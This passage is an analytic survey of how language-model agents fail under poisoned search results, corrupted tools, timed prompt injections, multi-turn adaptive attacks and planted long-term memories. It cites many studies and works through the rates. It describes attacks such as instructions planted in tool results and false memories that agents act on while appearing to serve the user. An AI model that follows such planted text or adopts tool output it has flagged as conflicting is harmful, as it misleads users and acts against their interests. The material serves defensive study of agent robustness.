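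In runs where the agent came across an invented brand, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended it 29.7% of the time at the first level, 38.6% at the second and 51.6% at the third. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 33.3%, 47.6% and 46.8%. Kimi-K3 showed no such rise, with 37.5%, 32.3% and 35.9%. These rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's on the invented webs, because the task was different and even a lukewarm recommendation counted as a failure. But they show that recent models remain vulnerable, and that the quality of a falsehood can change the failure rate by more than 20 points even when the amount of contamination stays the same. Part of the problem was again that agents rarely checked. Unless the prompt warned them about poisoned content, they looked for and opened independent evidence about the brand in only about 2% of the runs where they came across it.

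### What the pipeline stops

Planted documents may succeed more often in laboratory set-ups than in real systems. Many real systems split each document into chunks and search those. A second model, called a reranker, then re-sorts the best candidates by how well they answer the question. These steps may remove much of the poisoned text even without a purpose-built defence, such as one that guarantees a correct answer when only a few passages are bad.

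*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some support. The study measured how much of a poisoned document's similarity to the query survives in its best chunk. In 128-token chunks, documents from three existing attacks typically kept about a third of their similarity, and all of them fell below the level at which rerankers reliably selected a chunk. In 512-token chunks, they typically kept about 70%. However, documents that Nie and colleagues designed with chunking and reranking in mind kept about 81% even in the smallest chunks, and only 7% of them fell below the reranking level. Chunking therefore protects mainly against attackers who ignore it. It probably offers little protection against ordinary errors, since a wrong date in an otherwise good article easily fits into one chunk.

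The type of reranker matters too. Sung and colleagues tried one that favours variety among the results. It slightly improved the ranking of relevant documents, but planted documents still reached the top ten for 100% of queries on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus, the same rates as before.

Letting an agent control its own search can also help. Bi and colleagues tested Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B in two versions each. One could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open, while the other had to answer from the top pages of a single search, supplied in full. Both models recommended the invented brands less often in the first version. This held even on questions where both versions had seen a planted brand, so the agents weren't simply avoiding bad pages. But the agents that controlled their search were not much better at recognising why the evidence was poor.

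### Pages planted and exposure reached

If filters and reading habits determine how much contamination arrives, a curve of failure against planted pages combines two different things:

failure caused by the planted pages = P(exposure) × P(failure given exposure).

The first factor depends mostly on the search engine, the topic and the competing pages, and the second mostly on the model and the content.

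Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured the two factors separately for three open-source systems that run many searches and write a report. They used 176 questions in 11 groups, each on a single topic such as cancelling a subscription. For a page u and a group of questions, they define *recurrence* as

ρ(u) = (questions for which the agent retrieves u) / (all questions in the group).

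A page retrieved for every question has a recurrence of 1. One system, OmniThink, retrieved the same video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. A bad page with high recurrence can affect many questions, whatever its share of the web. But recurrence measures only retrieval, and the agent may ignore a page it retrieves.

To find out what happens after retrieval, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the agents' search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the text from one frequently retrieved page. They did not change anything on the live web.

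| System | Added words, as a share of all the text retrieved in exposed runs | Exposed runs | Reports citing the page | Reports naming the invented entity | Naming rate in exposed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.1% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 0.6% | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 3.1% | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

No report named the invented entity without exposure, so the overall rate is the product of the two factors. For Co-STORM, 60.6% × 50.6% gives 30.7%. The contaminated share of the text is a poor predictor of the differences between systems. OmniThink had the highest share but the lowest naming rate, probably because it passes on only the passages most similar to the report section it is writing. The share also depends on the denominator, since 13 added words are 0.1% of everything Co-STORM retrieved but about half the length of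 a typical search snippet.

Tripling the number of altered pages raised exposure far less than threefold, from 60.6% to 66.1% for Co-STORM and from 57.4% to 78.7% for OmniThink. The first page was already the one the system retrieved most often, and it retrieved the others partly for the same questions. In another test with three altered pages, the agents received whole discussion threads instead of snippets, with about 130 words of false text added at the end. The naming rate in exposed runs was 9 to 12 points lower than with three altered snippets, so surrounding the false text with much more unaltered text helped only a little.

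All three systems behind these rates used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and the rates include any report that contained the invented name, whether or not it recommended the product. Exposure would also be much lower for an average page than for one chosen because agents retrieve it often.

In Bi and colleagues' experiment, the planted pages were 1.1% of the collection. The published failure rates cover only exposed runs, which include runs where the agent saw the brand in a list of search results but never opened the page. Nearly all of the rates at the first level are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that for most models 64 of the 120 questions led to exposure. If so, the planted pages reached the agent on 53% of the questions, and Opus 4.8's failure rate of 29.7% in exposed runs corresponds to about 16% of all questions.

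In a later test, Zhang and colleagues gave Co-STORM 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from posts in online communities. These questions were more varied than the earlier ones, so the altered page turned up less often, and exposure fell to 21.5%. The invented supplement appeared in 10% of reports, about a third of the earlier rate. In exposed runs, however, it appeared 46.5% of the time, close to the earlier 50.6%, so the drop in overall failure came almost entirely from lower exposure. For this system at least, one could have predicted the failure rate in exposed runs fairly well from a different set of topics, but would have had to measure exposure again.

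## Corrupted tools, constant and sporadic

A misleading web page affects only the searches that turn it up, but a faulty tool can return wrong results every time an agent calls it. Suppose an agent uses four tools equally often, and a quarter of the results are wrong. One tool may always be wrong, or each may be wrong a quarter of the time. The contamination fraction is the same in both cases, but the agent could learn to ignore a tool that is always wrong, and it can't do that when the errors are spread across all four.

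### Four detectors and one investigator

Zhang compared these two patterns in the experiment with intrusion detectors. Three of the detectors labelled each record of network traffic as benign or as one of five kinds of attack, and a simpler one reported only "benign" or "anomalous". Corrupted detectors all gave the same false label, which was "benign" for an attack and a randomly chosen attack for benign traffic, and they reported as much confidence as detectors that were right. Persistent corruption affected the same detectors for a whole block of traffic, while sporadic corruption affected a newly drawn set for each record.

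The table gives accuracy under persistent and then sporadic corruption. The weighted vote counts each detector according to its accuracy before the corruption began.

| Corrupted detectors (of 4) | Qwen-7B | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Dawid–Skene estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 72% / 64% | 71% / 72% | 98% / 98% | 100% / 87% |
| 2 | 29% / 34% | 31% / 28% | 53% / 55% | 45% / 84% |
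| 3 | 7% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 7% / 7% | 0% / 0% |

Qwen's accuracy falls steeply once a single detector is corrupted, and it makes little difference whether the corruption is constant or sporadic. With 210 records per condition, the gap between 72% and 64% could be chance. The pattern matters only to a method that carries information from one record to the next. Qwen judged each record separately, so it could not learn that a detector had been wrong on earlier ones. The two votes don't learn from earlier records either, and their accuracy is also about the same under both patterns.

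Majority voting loses 29 points even though three of the four detectors are sound, probably because the simpler detector misses many attacks. When it misses one, its vote matches the corrupted detector's, and a random draw settles the two-against-two tie.

Qwen is about as accurate as the majority vote, but its failures are much less dangerous when a moderate number of detectors are corrupted. With two corrupted detectors, the vote gave the false label for about 70% of records, while Qwen mostly abstained. Both Qwen and Llama-8B switched to the false label at three corrupted detectors, with Llama-8B's rate of false labels rising from at most 10% with two to about 40% with three.

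Zhang read the models' explanations to see why. When the models abstained on corrupted evidence, 94% of their explanations mentioned conflict between the tools, even when three of the four agreed. When they gave the false label, 95% mentioned how many tools agreed. The models were in effect counting tools, and the attacker controls how many agree. Asking Llama to reason step by step raised its accuracy from about 52% to 87% with one corrupted detector, but made false labels more common with three.

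In another test with one corrupted detector, raising that detector's stated confidence from 50% to 99% increased Qwen's abstentions from 1% to 13%, but did not make it give the false label more often. Models can also abstain when uncorrupted detectors disagree. On 300 such records, Llama abstained 63% of the time, although the weighted vote got at least 99% of them right.

### How Dawid–Skene estimation learns which tools to trust

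The last column of the table comes from a method that estimates each source's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. It works in a loop:

1. Guess the true label of every record, for instance from the detectors' past reliability.
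2. Treat these guesses as correct and count how often each detector reports each label when the true label is y.
3. Use these counts to work out new probabilities for the true labels, and repeat until the results settle.

If detector d reports the label o_d, the third step is

P(y | all reports) ∝ P(y) × M₁(y, o₁) × M₂(y, o₂) × M₃(y, o₃) × M₄(y, o₄),

where M_d(y, o) is the estimated chance that detector d reports o when the truth is y. Multiplying these chances assumes that the detectors make their errors independently once the true label is given.

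With one persistently corrupted detector, the method works perfectly. The bad detector keeps contradicting the others, so its estimated reliability falls and the method gives its reports little weight. When the fault moves from one detector to another, each seems to be wrong roughly a quarter of the time, so the method can't identify which one to discount on a particular record, and accuracy is 87%.

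With two corrupted detectors, the order reverses. Two detectors that are always corrupted always agree, and the method counts their agreement as evidence of reliability. Zhang found that it rated the corrupted pair as almost certainly reliable, and its accuracy fell to 45%. Corruption had reached the one-half limit from robust statistics, beyond which the data can't be used to tell which detectors are corrupted.

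Sporadic corruption of two detectors creates no such permanent pair. The errors in this experiment also had a direction that the method could learn. Each detector is now corrupted half of the time, so it reports a real port scan as a port scan half of the time and as benign the other half. It reports benign traffic as benign half of the time but as a port scan only a tenth of the time, because the false alarms are spread over five kinds of attack. Suppose two detectors report a port scan and two report benign traffic. If we ignore the simpler detector's cruder labels, the reports have a probability of

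- ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.0625 if it is a port scan;
- 1/10 × 1/10 × ½ × ½ = 0.0025 if it is benign.

The method should therefore accept the alarm, which is right for attacks and wrong for benign traffic. The results are consistent with this, since one-sixth of the records were benign and the method gave the false label for 16%. If an attacker made false alarms and missed attacks equally predictable, the method would lose this clue, and its accuracy would probably be much lower than 84%.

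With three of the four detectors corrupted, the method fails whether the corruption is constant or sporadic. It starts from the detectors' good past record, so it takes three matching reports out of four as true, and each round of the loop reinforces the mistake.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that Dawid–Skene estimation can succeed even when most sources are spammers and majority voting fails. But it also finds that Dawid–Skene is sensitive to violations of its assumptions, while majority voting is robust to them. Detectors that all repeat one false label badly violate the independence assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) studies sources that deliberately break the model. Its conditions for identifying them include having more than K² honest sources, where K is the number of possible labels. With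 six labels, that means at least 37 honest detectors, and Zhang had only four detectors in total.

### A check that the tools can't influence

Zhang therefore added a check from outside the four detectors, which compares the raw measurements of a traffic record with labelled examples. For each candidate label, it divides the record's distance to the nearest example with any other label by its distance to the nearest example with the candidate label. A ratio above 1 supports the candidate. When the detectors conflicted or the check contradicted their vote, the language model received the check's result along with the detectors' reports.

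With three corrupted detectors, this raised accuracy from 7–8% to 87–88% for Qwen and from zero to 84% for Llama. Both models were still slightly less accurate than the check alone, which was right on every record. A fixed rule that used the check without a language model was also perfect with up to two corrupted detectors, but fell to 80–83% with three.

In the more informative test, Zhang corrupted the check itself by giving 5% to 30% of the labelled examples a wrong label, which lowered the check's accuracy to between 90% and 59%. The combined system deferred to the check, so it repeated these errors even when all four detectors were right and should have overruled it. Counting the check as a fifth vote instead kept accuracy at 98% or more when at most one detector was corrupted. When three were corrupted, they outvoted the check and the remaining detector, and accuracy was between 7%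 and 27%, while the system that deferred to the check stayed between 52% and 81%. The better design thus depends on how many tools are likely to fail together.

These results come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, on laboratory traffic recorded in 2017. Larger models may weigh evidence differently, although the 14-billion-parameter Qwen abstained more than the smaller one when a single detector was wrong. The corruption also never adapted to the investigator. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that behave plausibly while an agent tries them out and turn harmful only at the decisive action. Such a tool would easily mislead Dawid–Skene estimation, which gives more weight to tools with a good record.

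### A growing share of failed calls

Most agents call one tool at a time and can't compare four tools that do the same job. A fault in any call may ruin the task. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how success falls as faults become more common. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters handled 402 customer-service tasks while a program randomly made calls fail or altered their results, up to five times per task.

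| Calls with a fault | Tasks completed | 64.3% × e^(−2.8ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| 5% | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| 10% | 49.0% | 48.6% |
| 20% | 35.3% | 36.7% |
| 40% | 21.6% | 21.0% |

The last column gives an any-hit curve, in which ε is the fault rate. The curve fits well for such a simple formula, and it behaves as if each task had just under three calls at which a fault is fatal. Even low fault rates do harm, and a 5% rate lowers performance by about 11 points. The individual figures are a little uncertain, because each nonzero rate was run only once. Chen and colleagues also tested six larger models at the 40% rate. Performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, so the weakness isn't limited to a small model.

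### Faults that last and faults that announce themselves

For an agent with a single tool, the persistence of a fault matters mainly because it determines whether trying again would help. A tool that keeps returning false results can be much worse than no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model with a calculator solved 83% of maths problems when the calculator worked, 52% when it gave no useful feedback, and 14% when its feedback was persistently wrong.

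Misleading early search results did far less harm when later results were sound. On questions that required searching, the same model scored 44.8 out of 100 with good search results, 22.3 with none and 9.5 with plausible but wrong ones throughout. It scored 39.1 when it received a misleading result early on but could get good ones later.

An agent can benefit from trying again only if it notices that something is wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected a single fault into multi-step tasks such as booking travel or managing files. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also treated 26.8% of results that were fine as problems, so they may have caught some of the wrong values by chance.

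*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) varied both whether a fault produced an error message or was silent and whether it was temporary or permanent. To succeed, an agent had to retry after a temporary fault, and switch to another tool or stop cleanly after a permanent one.

| Model | No fault | Announced, temporary | Announced, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
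| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |

Making a fault permanent rather than temporary roughly halved success when the fault was announced, but made almost no difference when it was silent. The agents could have overcome a silent temporary fault by calling the tool once more, but they rarely had a reason to. Warning the models in the prompt that tools might fail made persistence matter for silent faults too, raising Gemini's success to 43.3% when the fault was temporary and 34.0% when it was permanent.

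Silent faults can do less damage than announced ones. In the customer-service tasks, Chen and colleagues' small model completed 6% to 15% of tasks with the various announced faults and 21% to 34% with the silent ones. The announced faults stopped the tool from carrying out the request, whereas the silent ones changed only the reply, so a refund could go through even if the agent then read a wrong figure. Kraishan also found that silent faults did less damage than losing a tool. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. Runs with a silent fault matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, and runs with a lost tool did so 39.9% of the time. These scores measure what the agent did to a database and can miss a false statement to the user, so they make silent faults look milder than they are.

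### The size of the error

A larger error in a tool's output can do less harm to a language model agent, because an absurd result may make the model suspicious. An agent that averaged its inputs would be harmed more by a larger error. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, had 14 models solve arithmetic problems by running code, and multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor. The models gave the false result as their answer in 35.5% of runs when the factor was at most 2, and in 24.5% when it was larger, up to about 100. Half of the altered results also had the wrong sign, which made the models more suspicious.

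Plausibility mattered more in web searches. The models adopted a false answer in 68.0% of runs when it was outdated or easily confused with the right one, in 36.9% when it was an invented name or an extreme number, and in 12.6% when it belonged to an unrelated question. A failure rate measured with random false answers may therefore be several times lower than the rate an attacker could cause with believable ones.

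Many of these mistakes were avoidable. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, yet it adopted the small errors on about half of those it could solve. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false results from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. Trust in tools may not fully explain this gap, because the two set-ups also differed in whether the model had a tool available.

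### How often the agent checks

The effects of persistence, error messages and error size all depend partly on whether the agent checks a result. If a false result has reached the agent, its chance of success is

Pr(success) = Pr(check) × Pr(success | check) + Pr(no check) × Pr(success | no check).

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi counted checks in the experiment that gave agents one false result per maths problem. They compared a compulsory review before the final answer with two optional aids. One aid was a fresh copy of the model that could review a result, and the other was a tool that tested a result by another method. Recalculating the result or checking it another way also counted as a check. The table combines results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

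| Policy | Checked | Success when checked | Success when not checked | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory review | 91% | 100% | 100% (5 trials) | 100% |
| Optional reviewer | 69% | 100% | 35% (17 trials) | 80% |
| Optional second method | 75% | 95% | 43% (14 trials) | 82% |

For the optional reviewer, the formula gives 0.685 × 1 + 0.315 × 0.353, or about 80%. Checks almost always worked, so most of the failures came from trials without one. The agents called the optional reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials and did most of their checks themselves. But these figures don't prove that forcing a check in the unchecked trials would have prevented the failures, because the agents may have checked mainly when the error was easy to spot.

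The compulsory review also benefited because only one call per problem was corrupted. In 11 of its 55 trials, the agent repeated that call and received the true value, which it could not have done with a persistent fault. If all 11 trials had failed, overall success would have been 80%, about the same as with the optional aids.

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of lasting fault with a code tool that applied the same factor every time the agent ran it. In the runs where two Qwen models adopted small errors, they had mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and written down the correct value 64% to 73% of the time, but still gave the false answer. Success after a check can therefore be much lower than in the maths experiment, particularly if the agent checks by running the same broken tool again.

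Prompts that ask for checks have had mixed results. In Kraishan's study, telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every tool result left their detection rate for silent faults essentially unchanged, at 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Yang and colleagues had somewhat more success with an instruction to verify conflicting results through further tool use, which lowered adoption of false code results from 40.2% to 30.4%. In the compulsory review, by contrast, a program stopped the agent's first answer and made it reconsider. This seems to raise the checking rate more dependably than a general instruction, though the evidence comes from 31 fairly easy problems.

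Checking also depends on whether the agent has the means to do it. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, corrupted 15% of calls to a calculator, usually changing the result by one or two. When the first call returned a false result, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 88.0%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 77.4% to 23.6%. Llama never repeated a calculation and Opus seldom did, but in 57% of the cases that could be classified, Opus replaced the false value without rerunning the calculation or mentioning a problem. Counting only repeated calls would miss these corrections and underestimate Pr(check).

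The same team then gave five models chemistry questions whose answers depended on molecular energies from a database. The models couldn't work out these values themselves, and when the database returned a false one, they used it in 97% of the cases that could be classified. They repeated only 2 of 718 faulty lookups. Accuracy was between 2% and 4% when the first lookup was false, and between 75% and 86% when it was correct. The models also stopped rechecking the calculator. gpt-oss-120b had repeated 270 of 413 faulty calculations on arithmetic questions, but it repeated none of 62 on chemistry questions.

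Without effective checks, the number of tool calls largely determines the failure rate. With 15% of calls corrupted, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the chemistry questions fell from 99.6% to 66.4%. The any-hit model gives the same drop if every corrupted call leads to a wrong answer and each question depends on about 2.5 calls.

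## Attack rate, timing and memory

The *attack rate*, the share of steps at which an attacker corrupts the agent's input, is a good guide to failure only if each corrupted input does about the same amount of harm. But many tasks have a few steps at which a mistake is fatal and many at which the agent can recover. Some bad inputs also keep doing harm long after they arrive, because they remain in the agent's context, alter its internal state or end up in its memory.

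Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a bad input ruins it only at the step where the agent sends a payment. An attacker who corrupts one step at random succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who can recognise the payment step succeeds every time, although the attack rate is 5% in both cases.

Suppose that each bad input affects the step at which it arrives and the next four. If an attacker corrupts four of the 20 steps, the attack rate is 20%, but the number of affected steps depends on which four. Corrupting the last four affects only those four, corrupting the first four affects eight, and corrupting steps 1, 6, 11 and 16 affects all 20. A single input has a lasting effect here, whereas a persistently corrupted tool has to return a new bad result each time.

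### A robot under attack

*Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) measured how the effect of attacks varied with the attack rate. GPT-4o steered a simulated robot that had to find a red can in a room. At each step, the model received a camera image, a map of the distances to nearby obstacles, and a text instruction from a human operator. The researchers replaced 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of these instructions with malicious ones. Some were obviously harmful, such as an order to drive into an obstacle. Others contradicted the goal less openly, such as telling the robot to turn away if it saw the target.

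Their main measure is the average of a score for each trial, which is

- 1 if the robot reached the can;
- 0.6 × s/S if it ran out of time;
- 0.3 × s/S if it crashed or kept producing unsafe commands,

where s is the number of steps taken and S the maximum allowed. The average is not a success rate, since a robot that never finds the can may still score up to 0.6. With no attack and no defence, the robot scored 0.5.

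The score and the success rate both fell roughly steadily as the attack rate rose. In rooms with both fixed and moving obstacles, the decline levelled off above an attack rate of about 70%. Zhang and colleagues think the difficulty of navigating was by then the main limit on performance. This is plausible, because once most trials fail anyway, further attacks can't lower the score much.

The defence consisted of a warning in the prompt, a record of recent actions, and a check that blocked moves ending too close to an obstacle. It raised the scores, but they still fell as the attack rate increased.

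| Malicious instructions | Average score without the defence | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously harmful | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Contrary to the goal | 0.13 | 0.23 |

These averages weight each result by its attack rate, so the trials at 100% account for 40% of the total weight. The defended model flagged only about 30% of the malicious instructions. Much of the improvement under obvious attacks therefore probably came from ignoring instructions without flagging them, or from the check on unsafe moves.

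In an earlier paper by the same team, *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024), the undefended score fell from 0.5 with no attacks to a low of 0.13 under obviously harmful instructions. With a defence, the score peaked at 0.67, above the undefended score with no attacks. Either the defence also helps with ordinary navigation or the results are noisy. Neither paper reports the number of trials at each attack rate, so the evidence supports a downward trend but not the exact shape of the curve.

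Even at an attack rate of 100%, the attacker controlled only the operator instruction, one of the three inputs at each step. The camera image and the distance map were always genuine, and the standing prompt still included the instruction to find the can.

The effect of the same attack rate varied greatly between rooms. When the team replaced half of the instructions with obviously harmful ones, the undefended robot took 16 steps instead of seven in an empty room. It failed completely in rooms with only fixed obstacles or only moving ones.

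How quickly an attack works also depends on where the malicious text enters the system. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), attacks through the robot's observations typically took 5 to 19 steps to push it off course, depending on the type of attack. Attacks that altered the task description pushed it off course at the start or after one step. The parts of the system that plan, act and check progress all read the task description, so a single alteration could mislead all three.

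### Attacking every second frame or every sixth

Researchers have studied attack timing for longer in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. In 2017, researchers proposed *strategically timed attacks*, which alter only selected frames the agent sees but still damage its performance over a long run. An attacker who chooses the moments well can do a lot of harm at a low attack rate.

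In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested fixed schedules instead. Their agents used *world models*, which learn how an environment behaves and let the agent predict the results of its actions. The agents worked from images in simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole. The attacker had full access to each agent's internal workings and made small changes to the pixels.

The table averages the published results for four agents on four tasks. The maximum score is 1. The targeted changes make what the agent sees conflict with what its model predicts, while the random changes are noise.

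| Frames altered | Attack rate | Score with targeted changes | Score with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| First half | 50% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Every second | 50% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Second half | 50% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Every fourth | 25% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth | 17% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Targeted changes to every fourth frame did little more damage than noise. If the score without any attack is about 0.96, altering every frame lowers it by about 0.41. If the loss were proportional to the share of frames altered, it would be about 0.10 for every fourth frame and 0.20 for every second frame. The actual losses were 0.02 and 0.18. The loss therefore barely grows at first, then rises faster from somewhere between attack rates of 25% and 50%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clean frames let the agent correct its picture of the world if enough of them arrive between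 attacks.

With the attack rate fixed at 50%, altering the first half of the frames did more damage than altering the second half for all four agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist in the agent's internal state. But early errors can also have lasting effects on the environment. For example, a pole that falls early may stay down after the agent's internal state has recovered. Task scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

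The team also proposes using regularly spaced attacks to find the lowest frequency that destabilises an agent and to study how its internal state recovers. The published scores cover only three spacings, so they give only a range for that frequency, and they don't measure recovery directly. None of the schedules targeted the most vulnerable moments, so the benchmark doesn't show how much worse a well-timed attack would be.

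These results may not carry over to language model agents, because a false tool result stays in the model's context after a clean one arrives, whereas a clean camera frame largely replaces the one before it.

### The position of a planted instruction

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested how the timing of an attack affects its success against a language model agent. The agent, which used GPT-4o-mini, performed 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a file. In separate trials of each task, Rashidi planted the same instruction in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. An attack counted as successful if the agent used the attacker's target, such as an outside email address, in an action.

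| Tool call with the planted instruction | Agent got that far | Agent then followed it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Most of the decline came from lower exposure, because the agent often finished a task after one call and never saw an instruction planted in the second. No task required more than three tools, so the zeros for the fourth and fifth calls mainly reflect the choice of tasks.

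Agents that did see the instruction also followed it less often when it came later, in 2 of 7 cases compared with 12 of 18. Rashidi suggests that earlier genuine results may have given the agent a firmer sense of its task. But the drop could easily be chance, and the tasks that reached a third call may have differed in other ways.

Rashidi concludes that cleaning only the first tool result would stop 67% of the successful attacks. That figure comes from the share of successes at the first call, 12 of 18, and nobody tested the agent with this defence. It also assumes that attacks are spread evenly over the five positions. An attacker who knew about the cleaning could target the second call and succeed 20% of the time rather than 60%. If an attacker could plant the instruction in every result, and it worked wherever it had worked alone, cleaning the first result would cut successes from 15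 of the 20 tasks to five.

Both reductions happen to be two-thirds, but the estimates are imprecise. With 20 trials per position, the 95% confidence interval is 39% to 78% for the 60% success rate and 8% to 42% for the 20% rate. The average also hides a higher success rate in tasks that involved reading files, where an instruction in the second result succeeded in three of four trials. Cleaning the first result would not have stopped those three attacks.

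Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the planted instruction at any position. But when the instruction was in the first result, the model made no tool call in nine of the 20 trials, so it resisted the instruction in at most 11.

### More turns for the attacker

Raising GPT-4o-mini's turn limit barely changed how often the attack succeeded in Rashidi's experiment. An instruction planted in the first position succeeded 60% of the time with a limit of three or five turns and 65% with a limit of seven. The agent usually finished before reaching the limit, and the attacker had only one planted instruction however long the task lasted.

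The results are very different when the attacker also gets more turns. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments, using attacks that unfold over several turns and adapt to the agent's responses. In one type, task injection, the attacker plants a series of instructions in what the agent reads, each making the next seem reasonable. Success against GPT-4o rose from zero with no attack turns to about 80% with a limit of five. Against a Qwen-3 model, it levelled off at about 90% after three.

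These curves resemble the any-hit model. Five independent turns, each with a 28% chance of success against GPT-4o, would produce the observed 80%, but the turns aren't independent because later ones build on earlier ones. A limit of five turns also includes any attack that would have succeeded in three, so the curve can hardly fall as the limit rises.

Jiang and colleagues compared this attack with a single message that told the agent to put the malicious task first.

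| Model | One message | Several adaptive turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A test with one message would make GPT-5.1 look almost immune. The two attacks differ in content as well as length, so the extra turns may not explain the whole gap. In a separate test, allowing more turns raised attack success more than giving the attacker longer to refine its text.

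Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack in this table, but it carried out the malicious task in 38.8% of cases when the attacker first planted false entries in its long-term memory. Planting entries in memory is another way for the attacker to gain more turns, because the agent retrieves the planted text itself.

### One write, many reads

Suppose an assistant stores one false entry in its long-term memory and then performs 20 tasks. It reads the entry 18 times if it retrieves it in 90% of the tasks, but only once if it retrieves it in 5%. In both cases the attacker has planted one entry, and that entry makes up the same share of the memory.

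In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how often six recent models would write, retrieve and act on false memories. They gave each model documents with planted text designed to make it store a false memory about the user. Some memories concerned preferences or beliefs, and others concerned actions, such as where to upload files. They then started new conversations without the documents, where half of the tasks were related to the false memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve from a pool that also held genuine ones.

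| | Related tasks | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| False preference or belief: retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| False preference or belief: acted on once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| False memory about actions: retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| False memory about actions: acted on once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |

The ranges cover the six models, and each figure is based on 100 tasks. Relevance makes the assistant more likely to retrieve the memory and more likely to act on it. Even for related tasks, retrieval doesn't guarantee harm. GPT-5.4 had the false preference in its context for 94% of related tasks, but when it had such a memory, it acted on it only 42% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories worked best when they looked like useful background, because the model could follow them while appearing to do what the user had asked.

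The expected number of later tasks that one planted document harms is roughly

P(written) × number of tasks × P(retrieved) × P(acted on given retrieval).

The models differed most at the writing stage. When they managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories about actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. Over 20 related tasks, the formula gives an average of about 14 harmed tasks for GPT-5.5 and 0.7 for Sonnet 4.6. For Sonnet, most documents have no effect, but about one in 15 leaves a memory that affects about 11 of the 20 tasks.

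Multiplying the rates for each stage only approximates the success rate of the complete attack. For related tasks and false memories about actions, the products range from 4% to 79% across the six models, while the complete attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases. The formula therefore seems to overestimate the harm for some models.

Most of an assistant's tasks will have nothing to do with a particular false memory. Suppose only two of the 20 tasks are related to it. The assistant retrieves the memory in 95% of related tasks and 15% of unrelated ones. When it retrieves the memory, it acts on it 80% of the time in related tasks and 12% of the time in unrelated ones. On average, it then retrieves the memory in 4.6 tasks and does harm in 1.8. The unrelated tasks account for more than half of the retrievals but less than a fifth of the harm.

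An assistant's retrieval method can remove part of this protection. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as placing all stored memories in the model's context. Such an assistant would read the false entry in all 20 tasks, related or not, and only the model's tendency to ignore irrelevant memories would limit the damage.

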